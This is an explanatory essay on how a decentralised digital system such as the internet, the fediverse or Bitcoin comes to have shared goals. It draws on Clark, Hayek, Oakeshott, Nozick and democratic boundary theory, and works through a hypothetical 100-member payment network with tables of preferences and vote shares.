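# Choosing shared goals for a decentralised digital system: whose interests count and how conflicts are settled

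## How a system without an owner comes to have goals

A decentralised digital ecosystem is a collection of users and independently run digital services that work together under common technical rules, with no single owner. The largest example is the internet, where separate networks around the world exchange data by following the same protocols, which are published rules for how machines format messages and pass them on. In an open social network such as the fediverse, people with accounts on tens of thousands of separate servers can follow and answer one another because the servers share the ActivityPub protocol. In a blockchain such as Bitcoin, computers that belong to strangers keep copies of one record of payments and check every new entry against the same rules.

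Carpenter (1996), in *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, wrote that "nobody owns the Internet" and that nobody can turn it off. Hof (2026), in *The Platform, Singular*, uses an imaginary letter to show what the lack of an owner means in practice. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a law, the KIDS Act, under which social networks would by default hide a minor's posts from strangers. A regulator who wants Instagram to comply writes to the Dublin office of its owner, Meta. Meta builds the app, runs the servers and controls the algorithms, so it can hide the posts from strangers everywhere. To get the same result on the fediverse, the regulator would have to write tens of thousands of letters, many of them to operators it would struggle to identify. Each operator controls a server, but not the software on it or the apps people use to read it. Even an operator who does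 everything possible cannot hide a post from everyone else, because the servers of the author's followers hold copies.

Meta can decide what Instagram is for and later change that purpose. Nobody has that authority over the fediverse, but the question of its purpose still comes up because its servers share rules.

### Why common rules raise the question

Shared rules make some uses of a system easy and others hard, whether or not anyone intended it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body that writes many of the internet's protocols. In *The Internet is for End Users*, a statement of the Internet Architecture Board, Nottingham argues that the IETF's decisions "afford some uses while discouraging others", and so define to some degree what people can do on the internet. IETF engineers often regard these decisions as purely technical.

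Quote posts, which share another person's post with a comment on top, are an example from the fediverse. The team behind the fediverse software Mastodon originally left them out because it had seen people on other platforms use quotes to harass others and twist their words. Mastodon (2025) explained that it changed course because many groups used quotes to build consensus and community and kept asking for them, and because the lack of the feature was keeping people away from the fediverse. Other users still did not want strangers to reframe their posts. Even without the feature, some third-party apps showed a preview whenever one post linked to another, which allowed a rough kind of quoting with none of the protections the team had in mind. The version that the team released in September 2025 lets authors refuse quotation. Mastodon's *Introducing quote posts* (2025) justifies this by the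 values of "safety and mental health" as well as by engagement. The team could only decide for its own software. ActivityPub had no agreed way to handle quotes, so the team wrote proposals that other developers were free to adopt or ignore.

Bitcoin had a harsher dispute in 2026 over BIP-110, a proposal that would have temporarily limited non-financial data in transactions, such as images and text. According to Faridi (2026), in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*, supporters regarded this data as spam. They also hoped for a less crowded network and lower fees. Opponents called the plan censorship. Roughly, supporters saw Bitcoin as a record of payments, while opponents saw it as a record of anything users will pay to put there.

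The supporters had 2.53% of the network's computing power behind them and needed 55%, according to Monitor's *Napad na Bitcoin hitro propadel* (2026), a Slovenian news report. They went ahead on 8 August with a fork, a split in which some participants copy the system and continue under different rules. In the first eight hours, their branch added two blocks (batches of transactions) while the main one added nearly fifty. The shared rules made leaving hard. The branch inherited a computing difficulty suited to the whole network, and with so little power it would have needed almost a year to adjust it, instead of the usual two weeks.

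The figures show which version most of the computing power supports, but not which side was right. Dashjr, in *BLAKE2b Proof of Work (Consensus layer)*, a draft from the losing side, maintains that the majority's blocks "were invalid Bitcoin blocks" and that the majority had attempted the hostile split. Nobody has the authority to rule on this, and computing power is a poor guide to what the people who hold and spend bitcoin want the system to be.

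Alvestrand (2004), in *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, rejects neutral rules as a way to avoid such quarrels over the internet, writing that it "isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF". Nottingham is more open to neutrality, accepting that designers sometimes stay neutral on purpose so that the parties can settle a dispute themselves and reach different results in different places. Even then, someone has to choose which disputes to leave to the parties.

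### Four things that people call goals

A shared system goal is an aim, limit or order of priority that people intend to guide the system's common rules. People use the word "goal" for several things, so two people who both say "privacy is our goal" may be asking for quite different rules.

An aim, or objective, is something to have more of. The early internet had a famous list of them. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, set out seven for the network that the US Department of Defense had paid for:

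1. keep communication going when networks or gateways (the machines that join networks) fail;
2. support several types of service;
3. accommodate a variety of networks;
4. permit distributed management;
5. be cost effective;
6. let new computers join with little effort;
7. account for the resources that people use.

Clark ranks the goals by importance and says that another order would produce "an entirely different network architecture". Although every line of the original list contains the word "must", the goals are therefore ranked aims rather than strict requirements, and lower ones give way to higher ones. Survival came first and accounting last because the designers had a military setting in mind, and cost is less of a concern in wartime. Clark adds that a mainly commercial network would reverse those two positions.

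The top-ranked goal directly affected the design. If two machines are to resume communicating after a failure, there must be a record of which packets of data have been sent and which have arrived. Some networks keep that record in the machines along the route, and then need spare copies in case one of those machines fails. The internet's designers put it in the two machines at the ends, where, as Carpenter explains, it is lost only if one of those two machines fails.

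A constraint is a limit that nobody may cross for any gain. Carpenter calls it "highly desirable" that the companies carrying internet traffic protect its privacy, but adds that this "is not a requirement of the architecture". Privacy was therefore an aim for carriers rather than a constraint, and the job of keeping messages secret fell to users and the software they ran. The same text sets a constraint a few lines earlier by requiring all designs to fit the internet's security architecture.

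Priorities among groups concern people rather than properties of the system. A system's constituency is the people whose interests or votes count when its goals are chosen, and a priority determines whose interests prevail when they conflict. Nottingham lists end users, network operators, equipment vendors, content owners, governments, employers and parents among those whom a standard can benefit, and argues that the IETF should side with end users when their interests conflict with anyone else's. This rule does not settle conflicts between end users, or cases where one person wants both privacy and reachability and cannot fully have both. For conflicts between users, Nottingham advises only keeping the harm small.

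Anyone can check a numerical target, such as a number of users or a maximum delay, but a target is useful only to the extent that meeting it serves the underlying aim. Nottingham regards growth in deployment, bandwidth or user numbers as an inadequate goal by itself, because people so often use technology to gain power over users. A network could meet all of those targets while its users lost control of their data.

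People also mistake means for goals. When Clark annotated his 1988 paper in 2013, he criticised it for treating gateways as a goal when they are a design response to one. Designers can also leave out goals that look obvious to the next generation. Clark found it odd that the 1988 list never mentioned security, which headed a list he drew up around 2008.

### Participants, stewards and the whole system

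A system has no wishes of its own. When people speak of its goals, they may mean the goals of its participants, the goals of a body that maintains the rules, or the goals that the shared rules serve in practice.

A system can work well even when its participants want different things. *Self-governing systems* (2025) describes such a system as a group of independent entities that pursue private and collective interests under rules they have agreed on and can change. It does not assume that their values and goals fully match. Its simplest example is a data centre with two software agents, one that switches processors on to get more work done and one that switches them off to save energy. Neither goal belongs to the data centre itself. A rule about when each agent may act would express a goal for the data centre, but that rule would have to come from somewhere else.

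Coalitions of participants also have goals, which are easy to confuse with the system's. More than a hundred organisations have backed European.Social's *The European Social Stack*, a declaration of eight common principles for open social networks. The principles include decentralised networks and the governance of digital infrastructure in Europe, outside the control of foreign companies or governments. A server operator in Brazil can use the same protocol without having any reason to share the second aim.

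A steward is a body that maintains the common rules or software without owning the system. The IETF is one, and Alvestrand carefully distinguishes its goal, mission and activities. Its goal is to make the internet work better, its mission is to produce good technical documents, and its activities are the particular steps it takes. It neither makes anyone use its standards nor checks whether they do, so it can achieve its goal only to the extent that others build what the documents describe.

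Stewards also have supporters with goals of their own. The Social Web Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents the foundation as a "neutral steward" for the open social web and names Meta among its funders. The foundation cannot make its vision of a web where users control their data the goal of the fediverse just by stating it, though it may well be sincere and many in the fediverse would endorse the vision.

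End users often have the least part in setting a system's goals. Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, observe that research on networks of software agents usually gives the citizen a peripheral role, as a passive source of data or a simple rational decision maker. Such a system still has goals, but its service providers and designers have supplied them by default.

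### Why people want decentralisation, privacy and efficiency

Three values come up repeatedly in these disputes. Their plain meanings are enough to show why each has supporters, before any formal measures are introduced.

A function of a system is decentralised when no party or small group can control it alone. Nottingham's personal statement, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, gives several reasons to want this. A party that everyone must pass through can block or shape what they do, which he calls the chokepoint effect. Such a party can also stop newcomers from trying out an application without permission. When a very large provider fails, many people lose service at once, although its greater resources may make it fail less often. Some supporters therefore want decentralisation as a means to freedom or reliability. Others want it for its own sake and would not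 be satisfied with a monopoly even if it were reliable.

Privacy is people's control over who learns what about them, or a stated limit on what others can learn. The usual reason for wanting it is that whoever can watch people gains power over them. Services can have a reason too, since data that a small service never holds cannot leak from it or lead to a court case against it. In an open letter published by the Social Web Foundation (2026), small social networks object that parts of the KIDS Act would force them to collect sensitive information about all their users that they "do not wish to have".

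Efficiency here means low cost, delay and error for a given service, not the economists' Pareto efficiency, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Nottingham grants that large providers can pass on their savings as lower prices and better products, and can sometimes offer a service that would be unprofitable at a smaller scale. He gives card payments as an example of a risky function that benefits from having a few specialised organisations. People who have little money to spare, or who need a payment to arrive today, have good reason to care about efficiency.

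### An example network

Suppose 100 organisations jointly run a network through which people send money and prove facts about themselves, such as their age. Each organisation has one vote. The network needs a new common design, and engineers have drawn up three.

Design D puts decentralisation first. Every member keeps and checks a full copy of the shared record, so no small group can shut anyone out, but payments are slow. Design P puts privacy first. Personal data stay on users' own devices, which send only the proof that a transaction needs. The proofs take a lot of computing, and members see very little. Design E puts efficiency first. A few specialised operators handle all the traffic quickly and cheaply, and they see most of it.

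| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 small independent services | D | P | E |
| 35 clinics and advice charities | P | E | D |
| 25 shops and payment firms | E | D | P |

The 40 small services fear that a dominant operator will cut them off. They can tolerate design P because an operator that knows little has less to use against them. Design E, however, would create the dominant operators they fear.

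The 35 clinics and charities care a great deal about privacy because they serve people who could suffer badly if a payment revealed an illness or a debt. They prefer E to D because only a few organisations would hold the record under E, compared with a hundred under D, and the clinics could bind each of those few by contract.

The 25 shops and payment firms choose by cost and speed. They rank D second because its shared record at least lets them trace a mistaken payment or a fraud, whereas P would hide the information they need for this and make them pay for the computing.

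The members have ranked whole designs, not values, so a clinic that puts D last may still think well of decentralisation. If the clinics instead demanded a constraint, such as that no member may see a payment it takes no part in, they would be trying to rule out the current versions of D and E before anyone voted.

Besides the vote itself, the members have to settle which questions require one answer for the whole network and which each service can decide alone, and then whose interests count, including those of the customers, who currently have no vote. Next they have to define decentralisation, privacy and efficiency, identify where these conflict, find out what people want, and choose a rule that turns conflicting rankings into one result. They then have to set limits that no majority may cross, decide what reasons to offer those who disagree, and work out how to adopt the goals and keep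 the network to them.

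## Deciding what the whole system must agree on and what its parts can decide

Some philosophers have argued that a large society needs common rules but no common goals, and engineers have made a similar case for the internet. If they are right, the 100 members of the example network should agree on how to exchange payments and proofs of age, and let each service choose its own goals.

### The case for rules without shared goals

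In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, the economist Hayek defines an economy in the strict sense as something like a household, farm or firm, where someone divides its means among competing ends according to how much each end matters. A country contains many such economies, and no single ranking covers all their ends. Hayek calls the order that arises from their dealings a catallaxy, from a Greek verb that meant both to exchange and to turn an enemy into a friend.

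Hayek's basic example is barter. When a farmer swaps grain for a smith's plough, each gets something more useful to them than what they gave up, and neither has to know or approve of the other's plans. They need only rules about what belongs to whom and how it changes hands by consent. Hayek argues that if people could cooperate only after agreeing on purposes, those with different purposes would be enemies, since they might fight over the same means. He describes a large society as "merely means-connected and not ends-connected". Its members do share one purpose, to maintain the order that helps each of them pursue their own.

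Email fits this description well. People with different providers can write to each other because their providers follow the same protocol, regardless of what the message contains.

Hayek also argues that people rely on knowledge that others discovered while pursuing aims they would not have chosen themselves, and that a society requiring its members to support one another's aims would lose most of this knowledge.

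Hayek acknowledged that a market constantly disappoints some people's expectations. It also does not ensure that more important needs are met before less important ones, since there is no common scale to rank them. According to the IEA's *A Quick Tour of Law, Legislation and Liberty* (2026), he rejected a "minimal state" that only enforces rules, and wanted taxes to pay for essential services that markets do not supply adequately, such as roads and public parks.

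The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished two kinds of association (*Michael Oakeshott*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People form an enterprise association, such as a school or a business partnership, to pursue a shared purpose. Members of a civil association are joined only by recognising the same laws. Liberty Matters (2024) quotes him describing them as "not partners or colleagues in an enterprise with a common purpose". The laws of a civil association work like hedges along a road, which keep travellers on it but don't determine where they go.

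Oakeshott objected to running a state as an enterprise, because its citizens would have to serve purposes that others had chosen for them. He did not object to enterprises that people are free to leave, so by his standard the 100 organisations may adopt a joint purpose, since they joined voluntarily. A patient whose clinic takes payment only through the network is less free to leave, and so is a small service once all its customers depend on the network.

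Oakeshott also thought that every actual state mixes the two forms. A state has to raise taxes and run offices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its laws can deal with "public bads" such as epidemics or air pollution without turning it into an enterprise.

### Letting people sort themselves

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) proposes a way for one society to have many goals. It starts with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. Every inhabitant can then leave for a world they imagine themselves. A world is stable if no member can imagine another world that they would rather live in and believe would last. A world ruled by a tyrant is unstable because everyone else would be better off in a copy of it without the tyrant, and would move there. Worlds also compete for members, so each person ends up receiving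 roughly what their presence is worth to the others.

The real-world counterpart is a range of communities that people can join if admitted, leave, and reshape together. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework. It protects communities from one another, ensures that members can leave, and otherwise leaves communities alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes it as a discovery procedure. Nobody knows enough to say which community would suit each person, so people try different ones, and communities adapt to keep their members. Nozick compares people who would plan one best society for everyone to cavemen trying to design the best society for all time.

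The fediverse works much like this. Each server sets its own rules and can cut ties with others, and users pick the one they like. But it also faces two problems that Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, finds in applying the thought experiment to the real world. First, people in the thought experiment can move freely, whereas real people may stay in a community they dislike because leaving is too hard. So if few users leave a server, they may be content or they may be stuck there. Second, the imagined worlds can't affect each other, whereas real communities can affect and even coerce their neighbours.

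Bader's more important point for shared goals is that people can choose their community but not the framework, which imposes its own ideals on anyone who would have preferred a different one. The blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses how the political theorist Chandran Kukathas takes this further by arguing that a state that guarantees the right to leave must also decide how easy leaving has to be. In a digital network, the same question is whether people who move to another server keep their name, contacts and old posts. No server can decide this alone, because the new server has to recognise what the old one hands over.

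Engineers reached a similar position in a different way. Clark, who had set out the early internet's ranked goals in 1988, revisited the subject in 2002 with three co-authors in *Tussle in Cyberspace*. A tussle is a continuing struggle between parties with conflicting interests, such as people who want to talk in private and governments that want to listen in. The paper advises engineers to design systems so that the outcome can differ from place to place. The parties can then contest the outcome within the design, whereas a design that dictates the outcome gives the losers a reason to break it.

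The paper also recommends keeping the things people fight over separate from the things everyone needs. Internet domain names don't do this. They help computers find one another, but companies also use them to display trademarks, so trademark disputes came to affect a basic part of the network. Even so, Clark and his co-authors do not regard a design that keeps the two separate as neutral, since engineers still decide which choices to offer.

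### What the rules decide anyway

The rules Hayek had in mind mostly grew over centuries without anyone planning them. The IEA contrasts this "grown law" with "made law", the deliberate commands organisations use to run themselves. Protocols are much closer to made law, since identifiable people write them within a few years for reasons they can explain.

Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols*, examined what such people had decided for four protocols. ActivityPub connects the fediverse. The AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, is meant to feel familiar to people coming from centralised platforms. Nostr's makers wanted a network that resists censorship. Farcaster is built partly on the Ethereum blockchain, which records who owns each account. The researchers read documentation and press coverage, used the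 platforms themselves and interviewed ten people who had created protocols, built software on them or knew several of them well.

They divide any such system into ten components so that one can ask who controls each. Four make up the infrastructure:

- clients, the apps that people use;
- spaces, the environments in which they meet;
- servers, which store the data;
- aggregators, which collect content from many servers and send the combined version back.

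The other six are user actions such as posting, the feeds that display them, the storage of posts, the storage of identities, filtering for a whole space, and filtering for a single user.

The protocols differ most clearly on three matters. One is who holds the identity keys, the secret codes that prove control of an account.

| Protocol | Who usually holds the identity keys | Who mainly filters and ranks posts | How hard it is to run the infrastructure |
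|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityPub | The server | Server administrators and apps | Fairly easy, with ready-made software |
| AT Protocol | The server, though users can move them | Mostly apps, with some filters that users choose | Servers are manageable, but an aggregator is very costly |
| Nostr | The user | Apps and servers, each in their own way | Cheap, but needs more technical skill |
| Farcaster | The user | Almost entirely apps | Costly, since every server stores the whole network |

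Each of these choices helps some people at the expense of others. A fediverse user who forgets a password can ask the server's administrator for help, but the administrator can also ban them or shut the server down. Nostr users are safe from that, but if they lose their key, they lose their account for good. A developer who had worked with both ActivityPub and the AT Protocol told the researchers that easy account management was a major reason for the AT Protocol's success. Someone has to hold the keys, so designers have to favour either beginners or people who want independence and can look after a key.

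The study draws on documents, the researchers' own use and a few insiders, so it is better evidence of where the rules place power than of how often anyone abuses it. It also does not refute all of Hayek's argument. Property rules give power to owners too, yet people still use their property for all sorts of ends. Developers have used Farcaster, a protocol for social networks, to build a service for event tickets. A protocol's users do not need to agree on what it is for, but its designers need some order of priority because they have to decide whether recovering a lost account matters more than independence from the server.

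Some goods also require every part of a system to cooperate. An author on Mastodon can refuse to be quoted, but the refusal works only where other software respects it. In the example network, a payment to a clinic stays private only if every service that handles it neither keeps nor passes on the details, so one careless service out of 100 can expose it. The clinics cannot solve this by forming a private community, because their patients also deal with shops outside it. Hayek allows for such cases under public services, Oakeshott under public bads, and Nozick under the protection of communities from one another, so the disagreement is over how many there are.

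Leaving goals unstated also has drawbacks. The AT Protocol allows anyone to run an aggregator, but Oshinowo and colleagues found that the computing is so expensive that Bluesky's own company typically does it, and developers without their own aggregator depend on the company. ActivityPub and Nostr are cheaper to run, yet many of their users gather on a few well-known services because other people are already there. Expense and habit led to this centralisation because the protocols did nothing to prevent it, and no one had to decide that low cost and convenience should outrank decentralisation.

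### Should someone design a market for AI agents?

Markets where the traders are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and make deals for people with little supervision, are a new test of Hayek's argument. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) sort these markets in two ways. A market can be set up deliberately or emerge by itself as more people use agents. It can also be permeable, so that trouble spreads between it and the human economy, or largely sealed off. They expect a vast, permeable market to emerge by accident unless people change course, and they argue for designing one deliberately.

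One of their scenarios is close to Hayek's barter. Two personal assistants try to get the same holiday accommodation for the same date, one for a user who cares most about the beach and the other for a user who cares most about public transport. They negotiate, and one gives way in return for virtual currency, which it can spend on something its user wants more. They can settle this without anyone deciding whether beaches or public transport matter more to society as a whole.

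The argument for design is that many such deals can interact badly. Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person has read one. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices, and Tomašev and colleagues fear that something similar among AI agents could spread to the wider economy. They suggest giving agents a separate currency as a partial barrier. They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, which would favour people who can afford the best ones. No single party can decide how separate the agents' market is from the wider economy, because that depends on what everyone does.

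Hayek could accept much of this programme. Limits on speed, reliable ways to identify an agent and a barrier against contagion are rules that apply to everyone without dictating any trader's purposes. His preference for rules that grow by trial and error is harder to defend here. Human customs had generations to adapt, but a market that can crash in minutes may do serious damage before anyone learns the right custom. Designers have no experience of such markets either, and a bad rule written in advance could affect every agent at once. This favours rules that people can test on a small scale and withdraw, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues give for sealed-off markets.

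Hayek would object much more strongly to their "mission economies", in which agents coordinate large amounts of computing power to solve major problems facing humanity. Someone has to choose the problems, which requires a shared ranking of goals, and he thought a free society should do without one. The objection applies fully if the mission sets the terms on which everybody trades, but it is weaker if people join voluntarily, or if a government pays for the mission as it pays for roads and leaves the rest of the market free.

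The proposal to use auctions for fair allocation has a problem that Hayek himself describes. What people offer for a thing depends on their income as well as their need, and the market has already partly determined their income. An auction among agents with very unequal budgets would therefore produce unequal results. Whoever sets the starting budgets has to decide what is fair, and cannot derive that from a rule of conduct that specifies no ends. The case for design is stronger on this point, as it is on crashes, but neither argument justifies giving the whole market a single purpose.

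### A test for each decision

Most systems need a few shared goals and can leave much else to their parts. The principle of subsidiarity helps to decide which decisions belong at which level. In the European Union's treaties, it means that outside the areas reserved to the Union, the Union should act only where member states cannot achieve an aim well enough themselves and the Union can do better because of the scale or effects of the action. Those who want to move a decision upwards must show that the move is justified.

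The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found evidence that decisions can be divided among several levels. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures that their users had managed successfully for a long time. Where these were part of larger systems, the users organised themselves in nested layers. Farmers on a small ditch dealt with its problems, while a wider association handled the canal that fed many ditches. Scholars call an arrangement polycentric if it has many decision-making centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. Ostrom's farmers could often see whether a neighbour was taking too much water. The operators of a digital network may be strangers in different countries, so they need other ways to check on each other. They can still place decisions at different levels.

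For a digital system, the choice of level comes down to three questions.

1. Does one part's choice harm people outside it? If so, the decision should move up to the smallest group that includes those people.
2. Must all parts make the same choice for the system to work? If so, they need a common rule, unless software can translate between different choices at a bearable cost.
3. Can people leave cheaply, and take what they need with them? If so, they can protect themselves from a bad local choice. If leaving is expensive, a common rule should make it cheaper or, where that is impossible, guarantee some minimum treatment to those who stay.

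The answers may show that the members need a common limit but not a common policy. Members can still disagree, especially about what counts as harm. The clinics may say that a shop's payment records harm their patients, and the shops may reply that deleting the records helps fraudsters. No test for sorting decisions can settle that dispute, so the members have to decide it together.

### Five decisions in the example network

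| Decision | Harm to outsiders? | Must all match? | Cheap to leave? | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of payment messages | Little | Yes | No | Whole network |
| Fees and design of each service's app | Little | No | Yes, if accounts can move | Each service |
| How long to keep payment records | Yes | No | No | Common maximum, stricter group rules allowed |
| Who holds customers' identity keys | Little | Partly | Only with a right to move | Each service, with a common right to move |
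| Who keeps the shared record | Yes | Yes | No | Whole network |

Hayek's argument best fits rules like the message format, which has to be the same for everyone and which members can agree on without agreeing on anything else. Each service can set its own fees and design its own app. A service that charges too much will lose customers, as long as they can take their accounts to a competitor.

Payment records are harder because each payment involves two parties. Leaving a clinic does not erase a shop's record of a patient's payment, so it does not protect the patient. Shops also need records to handle refunds and fraud. The network could set a maximum of, for example, 90 days, with exceptions where the law requires longer. The 35 clinics and charities could then agree on 30 days for payments among themselves, just as farmers on one ditch can have their own rules. The 90-day limit would be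 a compromise between privacy and efficiency, and so a small shared goal.

Each service can decide who holds its customers' identity keys. A charity whose clients often lose their phones may want to hold the keys and restore them on request, while a small independent service may prefer customers to hold their own. All services must use the same format for proofs, so that each can check a proof regardless of who holds the key. The network also needs a rule that a service holding keys must give them, along with the customer's data, to any customer who wants to move. The AT Protocol offers something similar, called "credible exit", but Oshinowo and colleagues found that using it takes effort and technical knowledge. If the network's rule works the same way, many of the charity's clients will be unable to use their right to leave.

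Designs D, P and E still differ on who keeps the shared record. The members could follow *Tussle in Cyberspace* and let each camp run the design it prefers, with gateways between them. This would work for payments within a camp, but a payment from a clinic's patient to a shop would pass from P into E, where the specialised operators would see the shop's side of it and perhaps enough to identify the patient. The small services would also depend on those operators to reach the shops' customers. The members therefore need to agree on who keeps the record for payments between camps, which may be most payments.

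If the members choose design E, they can still limit what its operators decide. Hayek wanted two separate assemblies, one to maintain the general rules and one to run the government's services under those rules. Similarly, the members could let the specialised operators run the record but bar them from writing the rules on access, fees between services and what operators may look at. Who writes those rules would then matter a great deal, because a clinic that disagreed with them could leave the network, while its patients might have no other way to pay.

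## Deciding whose interests count and who gets a vote

In the example network, a clinic has one of the 100 votes and its patients have none. Whether that is unfair depends partly on how well the clinic protects its patients' interests when it votes, and partly on whether the patients are entitled to speak for themselves.

Whose interests the shared goals should serve is a separate question from who takes part in choosing them. *Who Should Decide* (Valentini, 2024) illustrates the difference with a university that is appointing an assistant professor. The candidates have more at stake than almost anyone, yet it would be absurd to let them vote. An outside expert on the hiring committee may well have a vote, although the university does not make the appointment for the expert's benefit. In another example, which Valentini borrows from Nozick, people decide for themselves whom to marry. Rejected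 suitors get no say, but a decent person will still consider their feelings.

So people's interests can count even if they have no vote, but they then depend on voters who understand and care about what they need. The clinics probably understand their patients' needs. The shops have less reason to, and their 25 votes affect the same patients.

### A vote cannot decide who votes

Suppose the members call a vote on whether customers should help choose between designs D, P and E. If only the 100 members take part, customers can object that they were excluded before the vote began. If customers also take part, the members have already assumed the answer. An earlier vote on who may take part would raise the same difficulty, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

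Real disputes get stuck on who should get a vote. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic each held a referendum on it, while the British government acted for the citizens of Great Britain. Two sincere democrats could disagree about who should have voted. An old-style Unionist would have wanted a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have considered both of those boundaries arbitrary.

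Frederick Whelan concluded in a pioneering 1983 paper that democratic theory cannot solve this problem. Arrhenius disagrees, and his reply depends on what people take democracy to be. If it is only a method of deciding, they must have some reason for using it, such as making people better off, and they can use the same reason to decide who should take part. If it is an ideal of sharing power fairly, the ideal should determine who is due a share. Either way, the regress ends in an argument rather than another vote. People can still reject the argument, but they can examine it, which they cannot do if someone simply announces a list of voters.

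### Affected, bound or with most at stake

According to the all-affected principle, the people affected by a decision should have influence over it. Arrhenius supports it with the case of Barsebäck, a nuclear power plant on the Swedish coast opposite Copenhagen. Sweden's parliament controlled the choice of site, and the Danes had hardly any say, although they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

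It is hard to say who counts as affected by a decision. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it should be the people whose interests the decision actually affects, probably affects or could possibly affect. The first option is circular, because nobody knows whom the actual result will affect until the votes are in, and a different set of voters might have produced a different result. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. He accepts that this means giving almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, which he grants may be politically impossible and, while people's sympathies remain so limited, perhaps even undesirable.

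Goodin argues that including people with no stake in a decision does no harm because, if people vote purely on their interests, those with no interest will vote at random and make no difference to the result. This holds on average but can fail badly in a single vote. Suppose 100 affected people all vote yes while 20,000 unaffected people toss coins. The coin-tossers' yes and no votes will typically differ by about 141, the square root of 20,000, and the affected people will lose roughly one time in four. Real voters with little at stake may also follow a slogan or sell their votes, which makes matters worse.

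*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's broad version of the principle as the only coherent one, but objects that this version can no longer draw a boundary around the electorate, which is what people wanted the principle for. The members of the example network would learn from the broad version that their electorate is too small, but not whom to register next.

A rival principle gives a vote to everyone who is subject to the rules. Arrhenius doubts that this principle is narrower, though it looks that way. Someone who has never been to South Africa could still be prosecuted if they went there and broke its laws. If that is enough to make a person subject to a law, everyone in the world is subject to South Africa's laws.

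Valentini distinguishes two further meanings. A person may be subject to an authority because it threatens them with penalties, or because it issues commands addressed to them. A customer of the network is subject to its rules in both senses, since the rules set out what customers may do and a service can close the account of anyone who breaks them. A carer who has no account but whose name appears in a patient's payments is subject to the rules in neither sense, because they only allow other people to keep data about the carer. A principle that counts only those subject to the rules can therefore leave out people whom a privacy rule concerns.

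Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On their account, equal votes are right where stakes are roughly equal, as they may be for citizens in a national election. Strong feelings alone don't give anyone extra power. Arrhenius shows why a principle based on effects needs a limit like this. A man may be miserable with disgust at what his neighbour reads, but he should still have no power over it.

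Someone therefore has to decide which interests count and how much. Valentini doubts that any general principle can settle this. She sees democracy as a family of institutions justified by other values, such as equality, peace and respect for rights, and she thinks the right set of voters depends on the purpose and circumstances of the practice. Her view fits the hiring case well, but it helps less when people disagree about the purpose itself, as the 100 members do.

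### Adding people to the example network

Suppose the network also serves 20,000 customers and 2,000 merchants who accept its payments but are not members. Another 1,000 people, like the carer, have no account but appear in its payment records. 500 investors hold tokens, transferable digital units that the network sold to raise money. For simplicity, nobody belongs to two groups.

If everyone subject to the rules has one vote, the members, merchants and customers have 22,100 votes in total. Extending the vote to everyone affected adds the non-users and token holders, which raises the total to 23,600.

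If votes are proportional to stakes, each person's voting weight changes from one decision to the next. In a decision about how long services may keep payment records, each member might get 10 points, each merchant 1, each customer 2, each non-user 2 and each token holder 0. In a decision about the fee that merchants pay for each sale, each member might get 20 points, each merchant 20, each customer 1, each non-user 0 and each token holder 4. Merchants get more points than customers here because they pay the fee directly, while customers notice it only in slightly higher prices.

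| Group | Number | Share if all who are subject to the rules vote | Share if all who are affected vote | Share by stakes: keeping records | Share by stakes: merchant fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Outside merchants | 2,000 | 9.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 62.5% |
| Customers | 20,000 | 90.5% | 84.7% | 88.9% | 31.3% |
| Non-users | 1,000 | 0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 0% |
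| Token holders | 500 | 0% | 2.1% | 0% | 3.1% |

The 100 members currently hold all the votes. Under any of these rules, they would keep at most 3.1% of them. They might reasonably object that they run the services and carry the legal risk, and ask for a veto over some decisions.

Equal votes give merchants little power over a fee that matters far more to each of them than to a customer, whereas weighting votes by stake gives them a majority. But they lose that majority if someone raises each customer's stake in the fee from 1 point to 2, because poorer customers feel even small price rises. Customers and merchants then have 47.6% of the vote each. Whoever sets the points can decide the result before anyone votes, so the boundary problem becomes a dispute over points. A network could still use a rough version of the idea, such as giving merchants a larger share of the seats on a committee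 that sets fees, where people can see and dispute the choice.

### Putting users first without giving them a vote

The internet standards community has addressed whose interests count but mostly not who gets a vote. The Internet Architecture Board states that end users should come first when interests conflict, and it defines end users broadly. Nottingham explains that the end users of a protocol for managing routers, the machines that direct traffic, are the people whose messages pass through the network, not the technicians who run the routers. The term also covers some people who never use the system, such as a person in a photograph that software processes, or someone who enters a room where sensors send data to the internet. The carer in the example network would also count.

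According to the statement, engineers have no "unique insight" into what is good for users, and their close knowledge of some parts of the internet can even be a handicap. Consulting users is also hard, because the work is specialised and slow, and most people take no interest until a change affects them in a way they dislike. Government-sponsored delegates do not automatically speak for users, even those in their own countries. Civil society groups may not be representative either, though Nottingham considers them in many ways users' best-informed advocates.

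He advises seeking out the groups that a decision will affect and meeting them on their own terms, at events they already attend. The Board held a workshop with publishers and advertisers about a proposal that might affect them, and he thinks more would have come if one of their industry bodies had hosted it. Engineers should also put users' needs above their own convenience and above elegant design for its own sake.

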